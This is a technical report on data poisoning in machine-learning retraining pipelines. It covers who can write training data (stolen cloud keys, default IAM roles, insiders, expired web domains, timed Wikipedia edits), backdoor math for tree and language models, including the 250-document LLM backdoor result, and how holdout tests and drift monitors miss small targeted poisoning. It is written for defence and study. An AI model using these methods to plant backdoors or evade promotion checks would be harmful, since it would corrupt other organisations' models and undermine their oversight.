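X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their permission, published research on machine-learning platforms in January and June 2025. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, the January paper by Hawkins and Thompson, covered Microsoft's Azure ML, Google's Vertex AI and a commercial platform called BigML. In June, Hawkins added SageMaker and new attacks on Azure ML. Nearly all the attacks start with a valid credential, which an attacker might find in a shared folder, an internal wiki or a public code repository.

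Hawkins needed full access to S3 but only read access to SageMaker to replace a stored model on SageMaker. On Azure ML, an access token phished from a data scientist was enough to download a stored model and upload an altered one in its place. The altered files ran the attacker's commands when the platform loaded them, so these were attacks on the model file and not on the training data.

The SageMaker result also applies to training data, because full S3 access covers data files as well as model files. The same keys could have overwritten a training file in any bucket that had no rule against it. If a storage trigger started retraining whenever that file changed, an attacker who already knew the file's location would not have needed any SageMaker permission.

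Less detail has been published about the other two platforms, BigML and Vertex AI. Hawkins and Thompson list data poisoning among the attacks their research demonstrates, but the examples in their article are thefts. An API key found on GitHub gives access to private datasets on BigML, and a token from an engineer's computer gives access to models on Vertex AI. They don't state the minimum permission needed to alter a dataset. They do note that BigML's keys never expire, so a key that leaked years ago may still work unless someone has replaced it.

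Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues carried out the SageMaker and Azure ML attacks during authorised tests for clients. This is good evidence that real companies grant these permissions, but it does not show that criminals are using them. Hawkins and Thompson present their own scenarios as examples. Patel and colleagues cite the January research as showing that the three platforms are vulnerable. That seems a little unfair, because a platform that accepts a valid key is working as designed, and the customer decides how many keys can write to the data.

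### Applications and default roles

An attacker who misuses an application does not need to steal a credential, because the application already has one. How much the attacker can change depends on the flaw. If a form always saves uploads under a new name in its own folder, its users can only add files, even if the form's role has permission to overwrite every file in the bucket. Path traversal removed that limit in the Brainjacked incident.

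Some roles are too broad because someone accepted the default. *Shadow Roles*, by the cloud-security company Aqua Security, describes several roles that Amazon created or recommended during setup. SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account. The default roles for Glue, which prepares data, and EMR, which processes large datasets, had full S3 access. The Hacker News reported the findings in May 2025 in *AWS Default IAM Roles*.

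In Aqua's demonstration, a user loaded a malicious model into SageMaker from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Code packaged with the model ran under the default role and altered scripts in every bucket that Glue used for its jobs. Aqua did not alter any training data, but the role's permissions would have allowed that too. If a company with this setup loads an outside model, whoever made the model could change the company's training data.

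Amazon has since narrowed the default roles for SageMaker, Glue and EMR, and emailed affected customers that they needed to restrict their existing roles themselves. Accounts set up before the change may therefore still have broad roles, and Aqua does not report how many customers acted on the email. Aqua sells a tool that looks for such roles, but Amazon's changes support its findings.

Aqua found that Ray, an open-source system for running AI workloads across many machines, also automatically created a role with full S3 access. Anyone who took over a Ray machine with that role could write to every bucket in the account. Ray's security team had not replied when Aqua published its findings.

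### Insiders and labelling contractors

A data engineer can usually overwrite any row and choose its label. They also know how the company tests its models, including how much accuracy a new model can lose before the promotion gate rejects it. IBM's *What is data poisoning?* describes an insider who gets poisoned data past validation, but only as a theoretical case.

Labelling contractors have less control over the training data. A contractor who decides whether disputed payments were fraudulent can mislabel the payments they review, but cannot change the amounts or add new rows. For example, a dishonest contractor could label every disputed payment to one merchant as legitimate. This is the reverse of clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the inputs but leaves the labels correct.

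The company can reduce this risk by having a second person relabel a random sample of the contractor's payments. If the sample is 5% of the payments and the contractor has mislabelled 40, the chance that it includes at least one of the 40 is about 87%. On average, however, it would include only two, and two disagreements could easily pass for honest mistakes. The company would have to compare disagreements by contractor and merchant over several months to see a pattern.

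### Upstream databases and feeds

A training file usually combines data from other systems. The payments company might draw on its payment database and a feed of disputed charges from banks. An attacker who changes either source does not need access to the training bucket, because the company's data-loading program will copy the change into the file.

Whether an attacker can change old rows depends on how the program updates the file. If it rebuilds the file from the full history every night, an edit to a two-year-old payment will enter the next model's training data, but if it only appends new payments, the old rows stay unchanged. Appending also blocks honest corrections, which fraud data needs many of because customers often report a theft weeks later. A reasonable compromise is to accept label changes for, say, 90 days after a payment and require a person to approve later ones.

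The dispute feed needs particular care because it largely determines the labels. Anyone able to remove disputes from it could make thefts look like legitimate payments without editing the payments.

### Datasets that point to the web

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, while the images stay on other people's websites. A maintainer may have reviewed an image in 2021, but someone who downloads the dataset later gets whatever is at that address at the time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack that exploits this weakness "split-view poisoning".

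The attack was cheap because domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large public datasets. In LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 of about 408 million images.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domain names from ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

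Someone who buys a domain name cannot edit the captions or add addresses to the list. But the list is public, so they can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M. Their attempts to make a model misclassify a chosen image succeeded 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

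Maintainers have fixed part of the problem. Six datasets now publish hashes of their images, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would therefore reject 62% of the images still available, although many had probably just been resized or compressed again. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoids this by storing its own copies of the images. A company that retrains its own model should probably do the same if it has the right to keep the data.

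### Ordinary users

Some users can add training data without special access. Spammers did this by misreporting messages to Gmail. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who submits legitimate antivirus software as malware so that a detector learns to block it.

Users' control over the label varies. Gmail's users supply a label with each report, but a customer of the payments company can influence it only by disputing a payment or staying silent. A fraudster who controlled both the card and the merchant could make payments that nobody would dispute, and the company would label them legitimate. Fifty such payments would make up 0.005% of the million-row file, and the record of each would include a date and an account number.

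Wikipedia lets users change existing text as well as add to it. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a snapshot would copy a given article. An attacker could make an edit just before then, much as they could write a file just before a scheduled training run. The researchers estimate that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, ignoring bans and limits on editing speed. They also estimate that giving editors a day instead of five minutes to catch bad edits would raise the share they revert from 50% to 90%.

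Language models also learn from web pages, including the comments on them. Their basic training text has no separate labels, so a commenter controls everything the model could learn from the comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. In its simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the data filters. Overall, an attempt to plant a comment on a random page had about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the training data.

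At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. The true number may be higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and some sites require an account or hold comments for review.

Some opponents of AI already use tools that serve useless or deliberately wrong text to the programs that collect training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 documents from these tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one page in FineWeb, a training dataset built from Common Crawl. This is evidence that such text can reach training data, but not that it has changed any model.

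### Auditing write access

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* recommends asking who can contribute to the training data. The payments company could answer this in three steps:

1. **Direct access.** List every identity with permission to write to the training file's path. Include policies that cover the whole bucket or every bucket in the account.
2. **Access through another role.** For each role on the list, find out who can assume it (switch to using its permissions) or run a program under it. Repeat this for every new name until the list stops growing.
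3. **Access through an application.** For each program on the list, find out who can change its code or settings, and whose input it copies into the file.

The results might look like this:

| Who or what | How they can change the training file | Do they need to? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-loading program | Direct permission | Yes |
| 4 data engineers | Direct permission through a team role | Only for corrections |
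| Receipt-upload form | Direct permission from a policy that covers the whole bucket | No |
| Old notebook role | Direct permission from a default policy that covers every bucket | No |
| 9 analysts | Run their notebooks under the old role | No, they only need to read it |
| 12 developers | Can change the data-loading program's code | Yes, with review |
| 6 labelling contractors | Enter labels that the program copies | Yes, but only labels |
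| Customers | Make and dispute payments that the program copies | Yes, indirectly |

The first step finds only four entries: the program, the engineers' team role, the form and the old notebook role. The full audit finds 31 employees and contractors, plus every customer. It also shows which access the company can remove without stopping anyone's work.

The company may want to confirm the results by trying to write a file under each identity. It should run this test in a copy of the setup, because a successful write to the live path would start a retraining run.

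### Reducing write access

The most useful change is to keep receipts, bank feeds and new payments in a raw storage bucket and only checked data in an approved one. The analysts and the receipt form then don't need to write to the approved bucket, and the data engineers can submit corrections through the raw one. However, poisoned rows can still arrive in the raw data, and they will reach the approved bucket if the checks between the two miss them.

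Only one program should write to approved storage. If it saves each batch as a new file and never replaces an old one, an attacker who controls a data source can add bad rows but cannot alter earlier batches. The program can still act as a confused deputy by copying poisoned rows that pass its checks. The 12 developers who can change its code can also still change the training data, so each code change should need a second developer's approval.

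The company should enforce this arrangement with an explicit deny rule. Cloud permissions generally add up, so one forgotten role with access to every bucket can let someone change the data despite the other restrictions. On Amazon, an explicit deny overrides any permission that another policy grants. A rule that denies writing and deleting to everyone except the approved program's role would block the old notebook role even if nobody remembered it. It would not stop someone who could assume the program's role or edit the rule, so the company should restrict both permissions to a few administrators.

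Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a key that someone accidentally published last year would no longer work. But an attacker needs only a moment to overwrite a file, and the token phished from a data scientist in Hawkins's test was temporary. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped the Brainjacked attacker either, because the portal wrote the file using its own valid credentials.

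## How altered records change the model

The training algorithm has no way to check who wrote a row or whether its label is true, so it fits the model to altered and unaltered rows together. The effect of a few bad rows depends mostly on how many good rows describe the same kind of case.

### Training as minimising average loss

A loss function scores one prediction. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right label, and it grows as the model puts more probability on the wrong one. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over all rows. If *m* of the *n* rows in a file are poisoned, that average splits into two sums:

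$$
L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-m} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\, \hat{y}_j\big)\right]
$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *f* is the model with those weights, and ℓ is the loss on one row. Each clean row has inputs *x* and a label *y*, and hats mark the inputs and labels of poisoned rows. The poison rate is the share *m*/*n*. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) divides the loss in the same way to describe backdoors in tabular data, which is data arranged in rows and columns like the payments file.

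Every row counts equally in this average, so 160 poisoned rows in the fraud classifier's file of 1,000,000 supply only 0.016% of the terms. They can still change the model's output for an unusual payment, because that output depends mainly on the training rows that resemble the payment. If there are only 40 such rows, 160 poisoned ones can easily outweigh them.

### The attacker's two-level problem

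An attacker who wants to do the most damage has to predict what training will make of the altered data. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$
\max_{P}\; L\big(S_{\text{val}};\, \theta^*\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(P(S_{\text{train}});\, \theta\big)
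$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *S*<sub>train</sub> | The clean training data |
| *P* | The attacker's alteration, so *P*(*S*<sub>train</sub>) is the altered training data |
| *L*(*S*; θ) | The average loss of a model with weights θ on a dataset *S* |
| arg min | The weights that give the lowest loss |
| θ* | The weights that training produces from the altered data |
| *S*<sub>val</sub> | Separate labelled data on which the attacker wants the model to fail |

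The right-hand part is ordinary training, which the company carries out in good faith, and the left-hand part is the attacker's choice of data. *S*<sub>val</sub> contains ordinary payments if the attacker wants general degradation, a few chosen payments for a targeted attack, or payments with the activation pattern for a backdoor.

Finding the most effective alteration is hard because the attacker would have to train a model on each one to measure its effect exactly, and there are far too many to try. The attacker also needs to know the training data and the type of model. Attackers who don't can train a substitute model on similar data and hope that the same poison works on the real one. Most attacks without inside knowledge work this way, according to Cinà and colleagues.

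### Why backdoors need less planning

In a simple backdoor attack, the attacker gives a set of training rows the same rare pattern and the same label. Clean rows almost never contain the pattern, so the model can reduce its loss on the poisoned rows by associating the pattern with the label, and its loss on the clean rows barely changes. A fraud model would learn in the same way to accept legitimate payments that looked strange because of a fault in one card terminal.

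Models seem to learn these associations easily. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), a study of backdoor removal, reports that models generally learn poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. This is plausible because one feature explains all the poisoned rows, while real fraud takes many forms.

An attacker who poisons fewer rows needs a stronger pattern, meaning one that moves an input further from normal data. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated this trade-off exactly for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. If the neuron works as a linear classifier, an attacker who cuts the share of poisoned rows by a factor of 100 needs a pattern ten times as strong. If it can also adapt an internal feature to the data, as modern networks do, the pattern need only be about three times as strong.

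In the same analysis, the loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to the square of the poison rate, so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the visible damage. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on synthetic data and three sets of small images. As in the analysis, the networks that learned features needed weaker patterns. It is less clear how this applies to payments, because an attacker can make a patch on an image slightly brighter but cannot make a merchant category slightly stronger.

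### A worked example from the fraud classifier

A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is over 500 or whether the merchant is new. Rows with the same answers end up in the same region, called a leaf. In a simple tree, the estimated probability of fraud in a leaf is the fraction of its training rows that were fraud.

Suppose one leaf of the fraud classifier holds 40 clean rows, 36 of them fraud. The leaf's estimated probability of fraud is 36/40 = 0.90, and the company blocks any payment above 0.50. An attacker then adds 160 rows labeled "legitimate" that fall in the same leaf. The estimate drops to 36/200 = 0.18, and the next model accepts a kind of payment that the old one blocked. The holdout set would contain only about four such payments, so misclassifying them would barely change the score used by the promotion gate.

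This calculation assumes that the model is a single tree, that all 160 rows land in the leaf, that the clean rows stay in the file, and that the new tree uses the same splits as the old one. The last assumption is the least likely to hold, because retraining can change the splits. If the poisoned rows share a value that the 40 clean rows lack, the new tree may put them in a separate leaf. Ordinary payments of this kind would then stay at 0.90, while payments with that value would drop to zero, giving the attacker a backdoor.

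For this attack, permission to overwrite the file is considerably more useful than permission to add to it, because editing old rows takes fewer changes. Relabelling 29 of the 36 frauds as legitimate lowers the estimate to 7/40, or about 0.18. Getting the same result by adding rows would take 160 of them.

The table shows what happens to the estimate if the attacker adds the same 160 rows under other conditions.

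| Clean data in the region | Before | After adding 160 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 rows, 36 fraud | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| The same 40 rows, in a file of 10,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 400 rows, 360 fraud | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 4,000 rows, 3,600 fraud | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 40 rows, 36 fraud, with regularisation | 0.72 | 0.17 |

More clean data helps only if it falls in the same region, so another nine million payments of other kinds would not affect this leaf. With 400 clean rows in that region, the attacker would need 1,600 poisoned rows to reach 0.18.

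Regularisation methods stop a model from fitting small groups of rows too closely. The version in the table adds ten imaginary rows to each leaf, with a fraud rate of 1%, the assumed overall rate. It gives no protection here, because most payments are legitimate and the imaginary rows therefore lower the fraud estimate, as the attacker wants. It would slightly hinder an attacker who wanted honest payments blocked. If 40 legitimate rows shared a leaf with 160 rows falsely labelled as fraud, regularisation would lower the estimate from 0.80 to 0.76.

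A minimum leaf size has a larger effect. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) tuned two tree-based models for insurance data, and the best minimum was 27 rows for one and 170 for the other. The region of 40 rows can be a leaf if the minimum is 27, but the tree has to merge it with its neighbours if the minimum is 170. If the neighbours contained 200 rows with 4 frauds, the combined estimate would be 40/240, or about 0.17, and the model would have missed these frauds even without an attack.

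The larger minimum stops an attacker from creating a separate leaf with a handful of rows, but adding 160 rows brings the region to 200, enough for its own leaf. Raising the minimum makes small poisoning attacks harder, but it also prevents the model from learning small, genuine patterns of fraud.

Production systems usually combine many trees. A random forest averages trees that each learn from a random sample of the rows. This sampling should not weaken the poisoning much, because each sample would contain about four poisoned rows for every clean one in the region. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees, so a poisoned row keeps influencing later trees as long as the model's prediction differs from the row's label. Neither method would give exactly 0.18, but the poisoned rows would push the prediction in the same direction.

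### The near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data. This would make large language models harder to poison, because developers train them on so much text that even 0.1% of it would be a huge amount for an attacker to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments up to that time to test this assumption, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

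Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

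The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. An attack counted as successful if it raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

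Model size and the amount of text mostly grew together in these runs. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have cancelled out the dilution from extra clean text. A fraud classifier typically stays the same size while its data grows, so a closer comparison is the fine-tuning experiments, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller dataset.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when its input contained an activation pattern. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. They also fitted a formula to similar experiments with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. According to that formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would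 fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the model is trained. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it varied widely with the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success, but the lowest required 90. Order also mattered, and poisoned examples generally worked best when spread throughout the fine-tuning data.

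The researchers acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours, and that more complex ones, such as a backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in certain situations, may need more data. They also leave open whether backdoors from early training would survive realistic safety training.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even at a share of 49%. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the earlier figure of 250 as a safety threshold for other models.

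### When count matters and when proportion does

The loss formula explains why clean data gives so little protection against backdoors. Clean rows without the activation pattern contain no evidence about what the pattern means, so even a million more of them would not contradict the poisoned rows.

Poisoned records meant to make a model worse overall are diluted by the clean data, so their effect depends on their share of the training set. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that, on one dataset, a random forest's accuracy fell from about 95% to 92% when 10% of the data was poisoned, and to 78% when 35% was poisoned. A combination of 21 forests stayed at about 90%, but its accuracy on clean data was nearly five percentage points lower than the single forest's.

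Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the same question in language models. They measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted training text grew. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

$$
\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

Here ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the measurements. Simple theory predicts that *a* is 2, so doubling the poison rate would quadruple the damage. This is because the loss is nearly flat around the best weights for clean data, and a small shift in the weights raises the loss very little. In the training runs, *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A company therefore can't safely use a test on a small model to predict the damage to a large one.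 Halder and colleagues did not measure whether backdoors worked.

The tree example falls between these two cases, because the poisoned rows compete only with clean rows in the same region.

| What the attacker wants | Clean rows that compete with the poison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor with a rare pattern | The few that contain the pattern | The number of poisoned rows |
| Different answers for one kind of payment | Those in the same region | The poison's share of that region |
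| Worse answers in general | All of them | The poison's share of the file |

Percentage limits can therefore mislead. If the payments company investigated only when more than 1% of its million-row training file had changed, an attacker could alter up to 10,000 rows without triggering an investigation. If the file grew to ten million rows, the same rule would allow 100,000 altered rows, although the attacker might need to alter hardly any more than before. A limit on the number of unexplained changes would be stricter, and a separate limit for each region or merchant would be stricter still.

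### Measured results for tables and trees

Many retraining pipelines train tree ensembles on tabular data, but most poisoning research uses images or text. Tajalli and colleagues found only a few studies of backdoors in tabular data. They tested their own attack on five datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program. The attack success rate was close to 100% in most cases. The attack also worked on a model that Google's automated training service built.

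Their attacker has the whole training dataset and uses it to design the activation pattern. That access is realistic for someone who can read and overwrite the payments company's file, but not for a customer.

Kühlem and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees and neural networks on two public datasets much closer to the fraud classifier's data, one of health-insurance claims and one of vehicle-insurance fraud. In the health data, they added one false row to a training set of about 11,000. This halved the predicted claim for an identical customer without noticeably changing the model's overall error.

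This result may only show that the model memorised one answer, which would not make a useful backdoor, so the researchers also tested variations of each poisoned row that kept the pattern. Overall, the attacks worked well on models trained on one dataset and poorly on those trained on the other.

Routine data preparation can accidentally spoil an attack. If the pipeline removes duplicates, it will delete repeated copies of a poisoned row. If it drops a column that the attacker's pattern relies on, the pattern disappears before training. An attacker who doesn't know how the company prepares its data could easily fail for these reasons.

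*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports other results for random forests, trained on images. Poisoning 5% to 20% of the training images gave attack success rates of 99% to 100% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that tree ensembles can learn backdoors, but 5% of the payments file would be 50,000 rows, far more than the 160 in the worked example.

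A smaller share may be enough when one class is rare, as fraud is. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples in unbalanced datasets, reports as a preliminary finding more than 95% attack success at a poison rate of 0.3%. In the payments file, 0.3% would be 3,000 rows.

These experiments make it likely that someone could put a backdoor into a model like the fraud classifier. But none of them comes from a production fraud system, and they don't give a reliable estimate of how many rows a backdoor would take. The worked example is only arithmetic, so it doesn't give one either.

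### Accumulative poisoning of sequential data

The attacks described so far work on a whole file, which training usually reads in random order. Some systems instead update a model each time a new batch of data arrives. The order of the batches then matters, and an attacker may be able to use early batches to make a later one more harmful. Pang and colleagues call this accumulative poisoning.

In their account of continuous updating, each batch changes the weights as follows:

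$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \beta\, \nabla L(S_t;\, \theta_t)
$$

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the set of weights before the update, *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the new batch, and β is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇*L*, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. For a small step, the effect on a separate set of test data is approximately:

$$
L(S_{\text{val}};\, \theta_{t+1}) \approx L(S_{\text{val}};\, \theta_t) - \beta\, \nabla L(S_{\text{val}};\, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(S_t;\, \theta_t)
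$$

The product of the two gradients is positive when similar changes to the model would improve its results on both the batch and the test data. Learning from new data then also improves the test results, as it normally does. If the product is negative, learning from the batch makes the test results worse.

The attacker makes small changes to earlier batches to move the weights to a point where the product will be strongly negative for one later batch. They also limit how much the test loss rises in the meantime, so the model seems to be working normally. A single update on the later batch then causes most of the damage.

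Pang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When they gave a normally trained model one poisoned batch, its accuracy fell from 83.38% to 72.07%. In the accumulative version, they trained the model for 20,000 normal updates, then altered the data for the next 1,000. Accuracy was still 82.09% after those 1,000 updates, but the next update, on an entirely clean batch, cut it to 27.66%. An investigator who examined only that batch would find nothing wrong.

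The attacker needs much more than write access to a bucket, because they have to know the model's current weights and adjust each batch to suit them. Someone with broad access to a company's storage might be able to read saved models as well as data, but they would still have to keep up with every update. Retraining from scratch on shuffled data would also destroy the order the attack relies on. A pipeline that uses a warm start for each new batch is closer to the situation Pang and colleagues studied.

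A promotion gate should stop the collapsed model, because a drop in accuracy from 82% to 28% would fail any reasonable test. The danger is greatest for systems that update the live model directly and measure its accuracy afterwards.

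## What data checks and model tests catch and miss

Most attackers want the poisoned model to pass the promotion gate. Companies run routine checks on the data before training, on the new model before release, and on live predictions afterwards. These checks are mainly meant to catch accidents such as a broken export, but they also catch crude poisoning. They usually miss an attack on a small group of payments because they measure totals and averages over many rows.

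### Checks on the training file

Schema validation checks that a file has the expected columns and that each column holds only permitted values. At the payments company, it would reject a negative amount or a misspelled merchant category. It would accept a theft labelled "legitimate", because that is a permitted label. It would also accept an activation pattern like the one in Mitiga's account, in which each value is normal on its own, unless somebody had written a rule about that combination.

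A distribution comparison summarises each column, for example by its average or the share of rows in each category, and measures how far the summary has moved since an earlier file. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends monitoring for such shifts as an early warning of tampering. The comparison works well against bulk changes. If an attacker relabelled half the frauds as legitimate, the fraud rate would drop from 1% to 0.5%, which would trigger any reasonably set alarm.

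The attack on the decision tree in the earlier example needed only 29 changed labels. In a file of a million rows with a 1% fraud rate, that lowers the number of rows labeled as fraud from 10,000 to 9,971. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 100, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the attack would also go off on many clean files. Within the affected group of 40 rows, the fraud rate falls from 90% to about 18%. The company could compare fraud rates group by group, but the file contains 25,000 groups of that size, and real fraud also moves between groups.

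Comparing individual rows is a better way to catch edits to old data. If every payment has a permanent identifier, a short program can list each old payment whose label has changed since the last approved file. Most legitimate corrections arrive within weeks of a payment, so 29 changed labels on payments from last year would stand out. The comparison doesn't help when the attacker adds new rows, because those rows have no earlier version.

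### Why the holdout score barely moves

The affected region contains 40 of every million payments, so a holdout set of 100,000 has about four of them. If the poisoned model gets all four wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.004 percentage points. The score is also an estimate from a limited sample, and at 98% accuracy its sampling error is:

$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.00044, \text{ or } 0.044 \text{ percentage points}
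$$

| Quantity | Holdout rows | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible damage from the attack | 4 | 0.004 |
| Sampling error | 44 | 0.044 |
| Drop that the promotion gate allows | 500 | 0.5 |

The damage is about a tenth of the sampling error and less than a hundredth of the gate's limit. Enlarging the holdout set to ten million rows would put about 400 rows in the region and shrink the sampling error to 0.004 points, but the loss would still be far below that limit. A backdoor with a rare activation pattern can leave the score unchanged, because the holdout set may not contain the pattern.

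Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 1%, a model that accepts every payment is 99% accurate, so it would pass the gate and even look like an improvement. The company should set separate limits for missed frauds and blocked customers.

### Comparing the new model with the current one

AWS advises testing the new and old models on the same data and looking for specific areas where the new one does worse. Using the same rows removes much of the noise, because both models are scored on the same easy and difficult payments. Suppose the models disagree on 200 holdout rows for ordinary reasons, and each is right on about half of them. The difference between their scores would typically vary by about 14 rows, so four extra mistakes from poisoning still wouldn't stand out in the total.

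A person can read through 200 payments on which the old and new models disagree. A reviewer might notice four similar payments that the old model blocked and the new one accepts, particularly if software groups the list by merchant and type of payment. Reading this list seems a better use of the reviewer's time than rechecking the overall score. The comparison fails if the old model is already poisoned in the same way, because the two models will then agree on the affected payments.

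### When the attacker can reach the test data

All of this assumes that the attacker cannot change the holdout set. If the holdout set is in the same writable store as the training file, the attacker can relabel its four affected payments too, and the test will then count the poisoned model's wrong answers as correct. The attacker can also read the holdout set to find out which kinds of payment the company never tests.

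Test data split from the newly arrived file is even less useful. Suppose the attacker adds 160 false rows to the region and the pipeline sets aside a random 10% of the file for testing. On average, the test data will include 16 of the false rows and four of the honest ones. The current model blocks all 20 payments, so the test counts the 16 false rows as mistakes. The poisoned model accepts all 20 and beats the current model by about 13 rows, so the attack itself would make the gate favour the poisoned model.

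The company should therefore keep the holdout set in separate storage that the training pipeline can read but not write. The holdout labels also need to come from a source that the attacker can't influence, which is harder to arrange. Separate storage wouldn't help if false dispute records had produced the labels in both the training and holdout sets, because the holdout labels would already be wrong.

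### Monitoring after deployment

Drift monitoring compares live inputs and predictions with those from an earlier period. If a poisoned model suddenly blocks twice as many payments, monitoring should detect the change within hours, but it would probably miss occasional use of a backdoor.

Comparing predictions with what happened is more direct but slower, because someone has to report the theft first. If the attacker uses stolen cards, the cardholders will eventually complain, and the company can look for what the missed frauds have in common. It could then find a backdoor that every earlier check missed, but only after the attacker has taken some money.

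### The malware-feed experiment

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) reports several of these scores for a poisoned malware detector. Security companies retrain such detectors on a constant feed of new files. In the experiment, the attacker used public data to train a substitute detector, then modified real malware so that the substitute was more likely to classify it as harmless. The modified malware still worked. The researchers labelled these files harmless, added them to the training data and retrained the real detector.

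The modifications either added entries to a program's import table, which lists the outside functions it uses, or added whole sections copied from harmless programs. The accompanying table shows the detector before and after two versions of the attack.

| Measure | Before | After 2 import additions per file | After 8 import and 8 section additions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in the training data | 0% | 2.85% | 6.73% |
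| Accuracy | 95.8% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Recall (share of malware caught) | 94.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| Harmless files wrongly flagged | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| ROC AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Score needed to flag a file | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a file. Training on the lightly modified files barely changed how the detector ranked files, but the threshold rose, so the detector missed far more malware and flagged fewer harmless files. This model would have passed a promotion gate that checked only ROC AUC. It would have failed the payments company's accuracy gate, but the model trained on the heavily modified files would have passed that gate.

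Part of the lost recall therefore comes from a stricter threshold and might return if an engineer lowered it. The threshold probably rose because the researchers tuned the detector to keep false alarms rare. Malware labelled harmless looks like a false alarm when it gets a high score, and raising the threshold removes these apparent false alarms. Dolejš and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they report that the same files caused no loss when correctly labelled, which is a strong argument for getting labels from an independent source.

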